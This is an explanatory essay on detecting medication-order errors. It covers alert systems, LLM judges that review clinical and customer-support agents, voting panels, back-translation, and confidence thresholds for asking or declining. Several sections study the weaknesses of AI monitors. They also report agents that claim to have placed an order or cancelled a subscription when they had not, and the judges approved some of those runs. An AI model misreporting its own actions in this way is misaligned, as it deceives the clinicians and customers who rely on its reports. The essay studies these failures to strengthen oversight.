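But a system can have accurate alerts and still miss most errors. Suppose doctors place 100,000 orders for levothyroxine (the figures are invented). In 300 of them, the doctor meant 50 micrograms but ordered 100. In another 30, the doctor ordered 300 micrograms by mistake, and 10 more orders for 300 micrograms are correct. Software that flags every order for 300 micrograms will produce 40 alerts, 30 of them for real errors. Its alerts are right 75% of the time, about as often as MedAware's, but it misses 300 of the 330 errors.

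More information about the patient helps only a little. If the software uses the facts that the patient is old, has heart disease and is new to the drug, the probability of an order for 100 micrograms might fall from 40% to 5%. That is still 50 times the threshold in the earlier example. A threshold high enough to flag the order would also flag many orders that doctors intended.

### Combining rules with machine learning

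Some systems use statistics to learn which drugs fit which diagnoses. *A Probabilistic Model for Reducing Medication Errors* describes one built from 103.5 million prescriptions in Taiwan's national insurance database. It measures each link between a disease *D* and a medication *M* by its lift, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{P(D\text{ and }M)}{P(D)\,P(M)}$$

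If 2% of prescriptions list an underactive thyroid and 3% include levothyroxine, we would expect both on 0.06% of prescriptions by chance. If both actually appear on 1.5%, the lift is 25, a strong link. The model was 96% accurate for appropriate prescriptions but only 45% accurate for inappropriate ones. Since its sensitivity was 75.9%, the 45% probably means experts agreed with fewer than half of its warnings.

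*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) combines written rules with a model trained on pharmacists' past decisions to check prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The system has 44 rules about the patient, such as age and kidney function, and 1,129 about drug interactions. The model was trained on 75,200 prescriptions from a Korean hospital, 812 of which had required a pharmacist to intervene. If an order breaks a rule, the system gives it a risk of 1. Otherwise, the risk is the model's estimate of the probability that a pharmacist would need to intervene.

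Jeong and colleagues tested the system at that hospital (A) and two others.

| Hospital and test | Prescriptions | Alerts | Alerts that needed a pharmacist to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 88 (18.9%) | 12 |
| B | 966 | 310 (32.1%) | 82 |
| C, September | 417 | 117 (28.1%) | 22 |
| C, December | 31 | 7 (22.6%) | 4 |

Across the four tests, 120 of the 522 alerts (23%) needed an intervention. The alert rate is far higher than MedAware's 0.4%, but the drugs are high-risk, and the alerts go to pharmacists who already review the orders.

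The system caught every prescription that the pharmacists thought needed intervention. But like the auditors in Sydney, the pharmacists could have approved a dose that looked suitable but that the doctor had chosen by accident. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss errors that pharmacists did not recognize.

*Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. Precision often exceeded 75% in the studies of outlier detection, but those studies did not systematically measure recall, the share of all errors that a system finds. More than half of the 22 studies each took place at a single center, and researchers rarely tested a system at another hospital. Only one study used a language model, on 18 made-up cases.

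### Predicting which orders clinicians will void

Clinicians can void an order, marking it as a mistake, even when a pharmacist would have approved it, because they remember what they meant to order. King, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, tried to predict which orders clinicians would void, using 5,804,192 drug orders from the same Chicago hospital that Galanter and colleagues studied. Clinicians had voided 28,695 of these orders, or 0.5%.

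The best model could find about 20% of the voided orders if users accepted that only 10% of its warnings would be right. For every 100,000 orders, it would flag about 1,000. Clinicians would void about 100 of those and about 400 that the model had missed. King and colleagues concluded that the model would give doctors too many false alarms. But it could help a safety team choose orders to review, because a flagged order was 20 times as likely to be voided as a random one.

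Many of the useful clues were about how the order was placed. For example, clinicians voided 4% of orders entered by students, and they voided orders at higher rates when the orders apparently didn't come from a prewritten template. These clues could raise suspicion about an order with an ordinary dose, but they aren't enough to identify which of a student's orders is wrong.

The results are much weaker than those of the Korean system, partly because King's model did not use diagnoses, laboratory results or the patient's other drugs. The labels were also imperfect, since not every voided order was a true error. The model's task was also harder, which probably weakened the results further. A model can check an order against the kidney function in a patient's record, but the record doesn't include which drug the doctor meant to order.

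### Unusual orders and unintended ones

The following invented cases show where both methods fail. In each pair, the doctor meant the first order but not the second.

| Order | What the doctor meant | Does the drug fit a recorded diagnosis? | Is the order unusual for such a patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine, 300 micrograms, for a patient with an underactive thyroid who absorbs the drug poorly | 300 micrograms | Yes | Yes |
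| Levothyroxine, 100 micrograms, for an older patient with an underactive thyroid | 50 micrograms | Yes | No |
| Propranolol to prevent migraine, which is missing from the problem list | Propranolol | No | Perhaps |
| Metoprolol for a patient with high blood pressure and nausea | Metoclopramide | Yes | No |

The two intended orders cause false alarms. A doctor can dismiss these, although doctors who see too many will learn to ignore the real ones. The two mistakes pass both checks, so nobody is prompted to look at them again.

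Better use of the record could catch some cases like the last one. High blood pressure is so common that it could seem to justify many mistaken orders, so Galanter and colleagues asked their chart reviewers to judge whether the drug made sense at that moment. A patient with a history of high blood pressure who arrives with a severe infection and low blood pressure should not be starting another drug that lowers blood pressure. Software could check orders against recent measurements in the same way. It would catch the metoprolol order if the patient's blood pressure was low that day, but not if it was high.

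The order for 100 micrograms of levothyroxine is harder to catch, because the record may give good medical reasons for either dose.

### When the same model supplies the reason

An AI assistant could record the reason for each drug as it writes the order, so the doctor wouldn't have to enter it. None of these studies tested reasons written by the same model that wrote the order, so it is only an inference that such reasons would help. Whether they help probably depends on where the model gets them.

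Suppose a doctor says, "Give her hydroxyzine for the itching," and the assistant mistakenly orders hydralazine. If it copies "itching" into the reason field, a program can detect that hydralazine does not treat itching. This check can work even though one model wrote both fields, because the reason came from the doctor's words. But if the assistant chooses hydralazine first and then fills in the usual reason for that drug, it will write "high blood pressure". The order and the reason will agree, and the program will miss the error. The hospital alerts had a similar weakness, because they suggested only diagnoses that fit the drug the doctor had already chosen.

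A developer could make the reason more independent by having a separate model extract it from the conversation, with the drug names hidden, before the assistant writes the order. The developer could also require an exact quotation, which an ordinary program could find in the transcript. Neither method would be completely reliable. If the patient had also mentioned high blood pressure, the assistant could support the hydralazine with a real quotation about a different problem. A speech recognition error could also affect both the order and the reason.

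If the doctor gives no reason, software can try to infer one from the record. Jeong and colleagues had to do this because the right dose of some anticoagulants depends on why the patient needs them. Their program first looked for a recent diagnosis of a blood clot. If it found none, it checked whether the order came from the orthopedics department around the time of an operation, suggesting that the drug was meant to prevent clots. It assigned all remaining orders to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. For 252 of 284 prescriptions (88.7%), the inferred reason matched the one pharmacists had documented.

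These rules infer the reason for a prescription without using the dose, so the inferred reason can reveal that the dose is wrong. But the program was wrong about one prescription in nine, and each error could lead it to apply the wrong dosing rule and then question a correct order or accept an incorrect one.

Even a correct reason for the levothyroxine order may not be specific enough, because "underactive thyroid" fits both 50 and 100 micrograms. If the doctor had said, "Start her low because of her heart," and the assistant had saved those words with the order, a program or a pharmacist could have detected that 100 micrograms was not a low starting dose.

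## Can another model catch the error?

If a hospital stores the doctor's words with each order, a second language model could compare the two before the order goes through. Researchers already use language models to assess Lean translations and review benchmark queries, with mixed results. A model that checks medical orders may also have to read the patient's record, because the right dose can depend on a laboratory result that the request doesn't mention.

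*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) directly tests this idea. Ghafouri took runs in which an agent had completed a clinical task correctly, made copies with one error in each, and had six models judge both versions.

### One error per copy

The tasks come from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a health record using the records of 100 real patients, with identifying details removed. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for it, such as looking up a test result, recording a blood pressure or ordering a drug. An agent has at most eight rounds to finish a task, and in each round it can request data, submit an order or stop.

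In one kind of task, the agent checks a patient's potassium level and orders a supplement if the level is below 3.5. The task text gives a dose of 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below the threshold, so the right order for a level of 3.2 is 30 milliequivalents. A faulty copy might order 300 milliequivalents, enter 30 milligrams, or use another real patient's number.

Ghafouri ran two agents on the original tasks and on 15 new ones, added because only three of the originals required a drug order. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program that checked each step. Ghafouri selected 137 such runs and added 56 scripted ones, for a total of 193, then made 416 faulty copies of them with eight types of error. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to test whether the judges reacted to any change at all.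 These edits made little difference.

The simulated record acknowledges orders without carrying them out, so the judges assessed proposed orders. A check in a hospital would also have to assess orders before they are carried out.

### Why a high detection rate can mean nothing

A judge that flags every run will detect 100% of the errors. To avoid rewarding this, Ghafouri used paired discrimination, a measure taken from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026). The judge assesses each faulty copy and its correct original separately. Out of *n* pairs, let *b*₁₀ be the number in which it flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ the number in which it flags only the original. Then

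$$\Delta=\frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n}$$

This score equals the share of faulty copies the judge flags minus the share of their originals it flags. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs at random scores 0 on average.

Mohammadi's own experiment, in a simulated customer-support desk, shows how far detection rate and paired discrimination can diverge. One small judge flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. A larger judge, which read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the errors in four categories, even though none of those errors had changed the reply. Its paired discrimination was zero in all four. When Mohammadi ran the same judge on a newer version of its hosting software, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination stayed at zero. A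 company that tracked only the detection rate would have thought its judge was getting worse, although the judge had never distinguished these errors from correct runs.

### What the judge needs to see

Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges could read. In the results below, the judges had instructions to check each step for errors. Each row gives them one more kind of information than the row above.

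| What the judge can read | Discrimination, error leaves the answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges could not tell faulty runs from correct ones when they saw only the final answer. When Ghafouri asked for an overall verdict instead of a step-by-step check, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and still could not tell the two apart. They failed even when the error had changed the answer. If an agent reports a potassium level of 3.4, a judge cannot tell from that sentence that the record has 3.1.

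The tool calls let the judges check the patient number and dose in an order against the task. But the judges flagged 39% of correct runs, probably because they couldn't confirm that a dose suited a test result they hadn't seen. Adding the record's responses, which included those results, raised overall discrimination by 0.39 and removed most of the false alarms. With all the information, it was 0.75.

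Showing the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score and lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning makes a wrong value look better supported. Extra information can also hurt in other settings. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) traces some of a judge's errors in grading database queries to the result rows in its prompt. A hospital should therefore give a judge the request, the order and the data the agent retrieved, but may do better to leave out the agent's explanation.

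### Rules and judges miss different errors

Ghafouri also ran the step-checking program on the faulty copies. Unlike the benchmark's grader, the program doesn't use reference answers, so a hospital could in principle run something similar on live orders.

| Error | Faulty copies | Caught by the rule checker | Caught by the average judge | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
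| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts a test result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required test result never looked up | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order never placed but reported as done | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
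| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The checker caught no wrong codes, but a majority of judges caught all 60. The task text supplies the right code, which made these errors easier to catch. For example, a task may state that the code for a particular blood sugar test is 4548-4, so a judge only has to notice that the order has a different number. A programmer could have written a rule to make the same comparison.

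The judges had the most trouble with misreported values. Majority voting did worse than the average judge, because it misses an error that only two or three of the six judges notice. Some judges noticed the problem and dismissed it. In nine of the 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Clearer instructions might fix those cases. Mohammadi found a similar weakness when an agent's reply included an invented promise. In one run, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription when it had not. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run.

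The checker and the majority together caught 97% of the errors. The dozen or so that both missed must all be misreported values, because one or the other caught every error of the other types. A misreported value is an error in what the agent tells the doctor, so no faulty order in the test got past both checks.

That result makes the checker look better than it is. Its rules cover many of the errors that Ghafouri chose to insert, and it could not raise a false alarm because only runs that passed it counted as correct. The tasks were also short, with at most eight rounds each, unlike the long multi-step cases in PhysicianBench, the test by Liu and colleagues. All six judges were open-weight models, much weaker than the best models now available. Each faulty copy contained a single inserted error, often a large one. Every dose error was tenfold, so the study did not measure how often a judge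 would notice a smaller one, such as 100 micrograms instead of 50.

### How many warnings are real?

Most orders are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than real ones. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, flagged 85% of faulty runs and about 2.6% of correct ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 orders, of which 1% are faulty:

1. There are 100 faulty orders, and the judge flags 85 of them.
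2. There are 9,900 correct orders, and the judge flags about 257 of them.
3. The doctor gets 342 warnings, and 85 of them (25%) are real.

If 5% of orders are faulty, the share of the judge's warnings that are real rises to 63%. But some errors occur in far fewer than 1% of orders. Clinicians at Montefiore placed about 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. At that rate, only about 2% of the judge's warnings would be real, even if it caught every such error.

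These figures are rough because the 2.6% false-alarm rate comes from only 5 of the 193 correct runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. If 1% of orders are faulty, that range would mean that between half and an eighth of the warnings are real.

Paired discrimination can hide this problem because it gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight. The last column below follows from the published rates if we again assume that 1% of orders are faulty.

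| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | About 15% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | About 6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | About 20% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 40% to 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | About 6% |

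The larger gpt-oss model is better than the smaller one at telling wrong orders from correct ones, but doctors might soon learn to ignore its warnings. The right choice for a hospital depends on what happens after a warning. A sensitive judge could help a pharmacist who already reviews every order decide which ones to read first. But if each warning interrupts a doctor, the hospital needs a judge with very few false alarms.

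A judge can also miss dangerous errors without its average score showing it. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, yet it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none.

### Why six judges are little better than one

Combining all six judges raised discrimination to only about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. Voting works well when judges make different mistakes, but these judges mostly missed the same errors.

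Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges, the number of independent votes that would be worth as much is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

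Here φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one question. On another set of questions, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, but the panel was right only 77.7% of the time because weaker judges outvoted the best one.

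Using models from different companies doesn't remove the overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges supplied about 3.5 judges' worth of independent evidence, even when they agreed unanimously. Asking one judge several times may help even less. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the same model, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three answers had flagged the run.

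Adding a check that fails in different ways from the judges helps more. In Ghafouri's test, adding the rule checker to the judges' majority vote raised detection from 87% to 97%.

### Orders that are missing

A judge can point to a wrong dose in a note, but when an order is missing, there is no text to point to. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by making 500 pairs of clinical notes like those an AI might write from a consultation. Each pair had a correct version and a flawed one. The flawed version left out a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202.

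A judge's score was how often it rated the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the instructions and voting did not produce a usable detector.

The judges did better when they had a list of facts to check. In one method, a model listed the important facts from the conversation without seeing the note, and a judge then looked for each fact in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that told the model to make its own list and check the note against it caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of the correct ones, but only when the model was allowed to reason. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

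Ghafouri's judges were much better at noticing missing steps. The average judge caught 80% of the orders that an agent had reported but never placed. This was probably because the tasks were short and named the required steps, and the agent's answer often mentioned the order, so the judge had something specific to look for. A real consultation may contain dozens of details, and an agent could omit any of them.

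Listing the doctor's instructions first could help a judge catch duplicate orders. For example, a doctor might say, "Put her on 50 micrograms instead of 100," and the assistant might order 50 without cancelling the old order. The judge's list will have two items, start 50 and stop 100, so the judge can find that the assistant didn't do the second.

### Translating the order back into words

A judge model that reads the request may be biased toward finding the same meaning in the formal object the AI produced. Back-translation is meant to prevent this. One model describes the object in plain words without seeing the request, and another compares that description with the request.

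*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a written requirement and a formal statement (a program's contract or a theorem). In one pair, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the contract specified removing the last. The model that translated the contract back described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the judge detected the mismatch.

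Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging its accuracy on faithful statements and on faulty ones. A single judge that read both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language. Back-translation scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. Some of this gain came from better instructions, because the single judge improved by 3 to 5 points when given the same list of harmless rewrites to ignore. Letting the translating model read the requirement, which is normally hidden from it, reduced detection of faulty statements by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

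The main benefit of back-translation was fewer false alarms. For theorems in Lean, it rejected about 13% of faithful statements, compared with about 30% for the better-instructed single judge. But it also caught fewer of the faulty ones (88.4% instead of 95.9%). That may be a good tradeoff when errors are rare.

Strong judges may not need back-translation. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored above 91% by itself in every language, and with the better instructions, back-translation changed its score by at most about a point. In that comparison the judge could also read the formal statement, which had made back-translation less effective with the main judge. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Lean statements in which back-translation did clearly worse than a direct judge.

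The comparison can also be too strict. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested several checks on 2,000 translations of long English sentences into logic. A majority vote of three small judge models accepted 99.9% of the correct translations but also 73% of the wrong ones. Another method turned each formula into English and back into logic, then required the two formulas to be equivalent. It rejected nearly all the wrong translations but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones.

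Translating back can also hide a mistake. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. If an assistant stores "every other day" under the code for "daily", a model with the same misconception could turn the code back into "every other day".

For simple orders, a hospital could avoid this risk by using an ordinary program for the backward step. The program would look up each code and print the drug, dose and frequency stored under it, and the judge would compare these with the doctor's words.

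Doctors can read such descriptions too. In an experiment reported in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), physicians caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with back-translation than with an automatic estimate of translation quality. But *INVAR-Agri* cites a study of 52 users in which back-translation made them more confident without improving their translations.

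### Requests with more than one meaning

Ghafouri's tasks left little to interpret because they supplied the patient number, the codes and the dosing rules. Real requests are often vaguer, and a judge may approve a reading that the user did not intend.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes such a case from a test of question answering. Asked "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", the model sensibly replied that the boy and girl have no names. But according to the reference answer, the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The judge approved the reply even though it had the reference answer. This was the judge's only mistake in the 30 verdicts that the researchers checked by hand. An actual user would probably have noticed at once that the model had misread the question.

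Clark and Katz found the same problem with a checker that does not use a language model for its verdicts. Their program uses a hand-built grammar of English to find the possible meanings of a sentence, then accepts a formula if it is equivalent to any of them. It was almost always right on the test sentences, but ten of its mistakes on the long sentences came from ambiguity. Five involved sentences like "A girl saw every boy", which could refer to one girl or to several. A hospital instruction such as "A nurse should check every patient tonight" has the same ambiguity. The other five were errors like accepting "no patients are fasting" as a translation of "some patients are not fasting", a reading that the grammar allows but few speakers would intend.

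Ambiguity also makes judges harder to evaluate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that when an item has several correct ratings, the way researchers collect and combine human ratings can change which judge appears best. A test that allows only one answer may penalize a judge for accepting another reasonable answer.

If a doctor asks for "a low starting dose of levothyroxine", a second model checking the order can reject 100 micrograms. But it has no basis for choosing between 25 and 50 micrograms, because both fit the request.

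## When should the system ask or decline?

The assistant could ask the doctor, "25 or 50?" A question works here because the request could mean either. It works less well when the request has one sensible meaning and the model misses it.

Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can go wrong in both ways. It could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or dropping every repeated number (1, 3, 4), so even a perfect reader would have to ask or guess. If the user instead writes, "Delete every number that appears more than once, including the first copy," only 1, 3, 4 fits. A model that has learned from thousands of programs that keep one copy may still write a program that does the same, and nothing in the request will prompt it to ask. A question can prevent this mistake only if the system has some sign that the model might be wrong.

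### Measuring doubt

One possible sign of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output, but this understates the model's confidence if the same meaning can take many forms. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three programs that all keep one copy, the probability of that meaning is 0.9. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy for database queries, which is to ignore uninformative tokens and focus on those linked to the database's tables and columns.

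Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, measured the calibration of popular models on four semantic parsing datasets and found that it varied with both the model and the dataset. A hospital therefore can't safely reuse a confidence threshold from someone else's test. Asking the model to check its own work may be worse than rescaling its probabilities, which performed better in a 2024 study of database queries cited in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026).

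The other common method is to sample several outputs and count how many behave alike. In the list example, software could request five programs, run each on 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, and group them by result. The invented counts below show what this method can and can't reveal.

| Request | Programs that return 1, 2, 3, 4 | Programs that return 1, 3, 4 | What the user wanted | Is there a sign of trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
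| "Remove duplicates" | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | Yes |
| "Remove duplicates" | 5 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 | No |
| "Delete every number that appears more than once, including the first copy" | 2 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 | Yes |
| "Delete every number that appears more than once, including the first copy" | 5 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 | No |

Disagreement among the programs can expose either kind of error, but it doesn't show which kind. It exposes neither when the model has a strong habit, because the programs then tend to agree. The choice of input matters too, because all the programs would agree on a list with no repeats.

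For databases, *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) runs the sampled queries, groups those that return identical results, and uses each group's share of the total as its confidence. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends this kind of check when a user needs high assurance and has time to run the extra queries, and token probabilities when there isn't time.

### When all the samples agree

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested sample agreement on a product made by the company they founded. GPT-5.1 answered each question five times, and the system showed the first answer. They counted how many of the five results matched the one shown, which always counted as a match.

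| Results that match the answer shown | Spider: right / wrong | Share right | BIRD: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 849 / 40 | 95.5% | 970 / 107 | 90.1% |
| 3 | 27 / 7 | 79% | 95 / 35 | 73% |
| 2 or fewer | 34 / 26 | 57% | 110 / 107 | 51% |

Answers that more samples agreed on were right more often. But 40 of the 73 wrong answers on Spider had at least four samples in agreement, so a system that relied on agreement would have shown them without a warning. The exact counts are uncertain because another model graded the answers and people checked only ten of its grades.

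Venkat and Anjali illustrate how every sample can be wrong in the same way. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows whose location column names the state, and it returns 2. The correct answer is 213. The query undercounts because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now puts the state in the first part of each site's identifier. The question is clear, but a model that doesn't know about the change could make the same mistake every time.

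A second model may have different tendencies. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results differed from GPT-5.1's on 28% of the Spider questions. GPT-5.1 was right on 81.0% of those questions, compared with 92.6% overall. Comparing the two models' results gave some warning of errors that the five samples had missed, but it couldn't supply a local convention that nobody had written down.

### How sure is sure enough?

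Suppose a correct action earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and declining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for acting is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). Acting is better than declining when this is above zero:

$$p-c(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the system should act whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake does 10 times as much harm, the probability *p* that the system is right has to exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. At 100 times, *p* has to exceed about 0.99.

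With *c* = 10, the system should show GPT-5.1's Spider answers only when at least four of the five samples agree, because 95.5% of those answers are right. This rule earns 849 − 400 = 449 points, compared with 180 for showing every answer. On BIRD, the same rule loses 100 points, because only 90.1% of the answers it shows are right, which is just under the threshold. A company that chose the rule using Spider and then applied it to BIRD's harder questions would have done better to answer none of them. *p* also has to come from measured accuracy, because the share of samples that agree can differ from it. When three of five samples agreed, the answers were right 73% to 79% of the time, not 60%.

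Asking is a third option. Suppose, using invented figures, that we subtract 0.2 points for the doctor's time when the system asks a question, and that the system is right 98% of the time after the reply. With *c* = 10, asking is worth 0.98 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.58 points. If the system is 60% sure, acting is worth −3.4, so it should ask. If it is 99% sure, acting is worth 0.89, so it should act. Acting and asking are worth the same at about 96%. Between 91% and 96%, acting is better than declining, but asking is better than both.

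This calculation assumes that the assistant asks about the right detail. If the assistant has misread the dose and asks whether the patient can swallow tablets, the doctor loses time and the dose stays wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which an agent asks only when it expects the reply to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next action.

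### Scoring answers about hospital records

A 2024 competition used a penalty of this kind to score systems that answer questions about hospital records. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, describe a test with 934 questions that the database could answer and 233 that it couldn't. The reliability score, which comes from *TrustSQL* (2024), has these values:

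| | The system answers correctly | The system answers wrongly | The system declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | −*c* | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | Not possible | −*c* | 1 |

Declining can earn a point here, which raises the threshold slightly. If *u* is the probability that the question is unanswerable, a system should answer only when

$$p>\frac{c+u}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 10 and *u* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.914 instead of 0.909. Since *p* can't exceed 1 − *u*, at this value of *c* the system should always decline if it estimates more than a 1 in 12 chance that the question is unanswerable.

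The organizers ranked the eight teams with *c* = 10. The counts below follow from the published scores. In these counts, "right" includes declining an unanswerable question.

| System | How it decided whether to decline | Right | Wrong | Answerable questions it declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research and KAIST | Extra training on unanswerable questions | 1,029 | 8 | 130 | 81.3 |
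| PromptMind | Answered only if three models agreed | 964 | 9 | 194 | 74.9 |
| KU-DMIS | Answered only if its samples agreed | 841 | 15 | 311 | 59.2 |
| Project PRIMUS | Instructions and examples in the prompt | 165 | 849 | 153 | −713.4 |
| Decline everything | – | 233 | 0 | 934 | 20.0 |

The winning system kept its error rate to about 1% of the queries it produced by declining 130 questions that had answers. If one wrong answer did more than about 100 times as much harm as a right one did good, the hospital would have been better off with a system that declined everything. Under the harshest penalty, where one error outweighs all the other questions together, every team scored below zero.

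The test was easier than real hospital use in some ways. Its database had only 100 patients, so some wrong queries may have returned the right result by coincidence. Lee and colleagues also removed duplicate values from different tables to make the questions less ambiguous.

Later tests include more ambiguity. *SCARE* (2025) has vague questions such as "Weight?" and others with words like "common" added. GPT-5 mini identified 44.3% of the ambiguous questions when it did everything in one step, and 75.8% when the researchers added a classification step. But with that step, the system covered 91.7% of the answerable questions whose original query was already correct, down from 99.3%.

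Another successor, *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), lets an agent talk to a simulated user and gives it five attempts at each task. The share of tasks that agents completed at least once exceeded the share they completed every time by over 36 percentage points, and by as much as about 60. An agent that succeeds on only some attempts should often be uncertain whether any single attempt is correct.

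### Do models notice that a request is ambiguous?

*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) pairs databases with questions designed to have several readings, even for someone who can see the data. The most advanced models of the time struggled to find those readings.

*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the user only if different readings of a question give different results. One agent gives the most likely reading, another has to find a different one, and the system runs a query for each. In "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas," for example, the price may apply to both or only to the wellness programs. One query returns two businesses and the other returns six, so the system asks.

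Using only the table structure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every reading for 70.1% of the AMBROSIA questions with this method, compared with 52.0% when simply asked for several readings. With the full database, the model found every reading for 75.8% of the questions with this method. But for a third of the questions it also returned more results than the reference answer contained, and each extra result could lead the system to ask an unnecessary question.

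The system can compare results to avoid asking about a difference that doesn't affect today's answer. This suits a question that someone asks once, but not a query that a hospital saves and reruns. The warfarin query with the missing brackets returned the right names until a younger patient started the drug.

*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 101 ambiguous questions about unmodified, realistic databases. One asks how many GitHub issues "are opened in 2025", which may or may not include older issues reopened that year. A simulated user who knew the intended reading answered the models' clarifying questions.

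| Model | Found every ambiguity and reading | Found them all and nothing extra | Query correct if told the right reading | Query correct after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 9.3% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4% | 13.8% | 65.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.0% | 67.9% | 38.6% |

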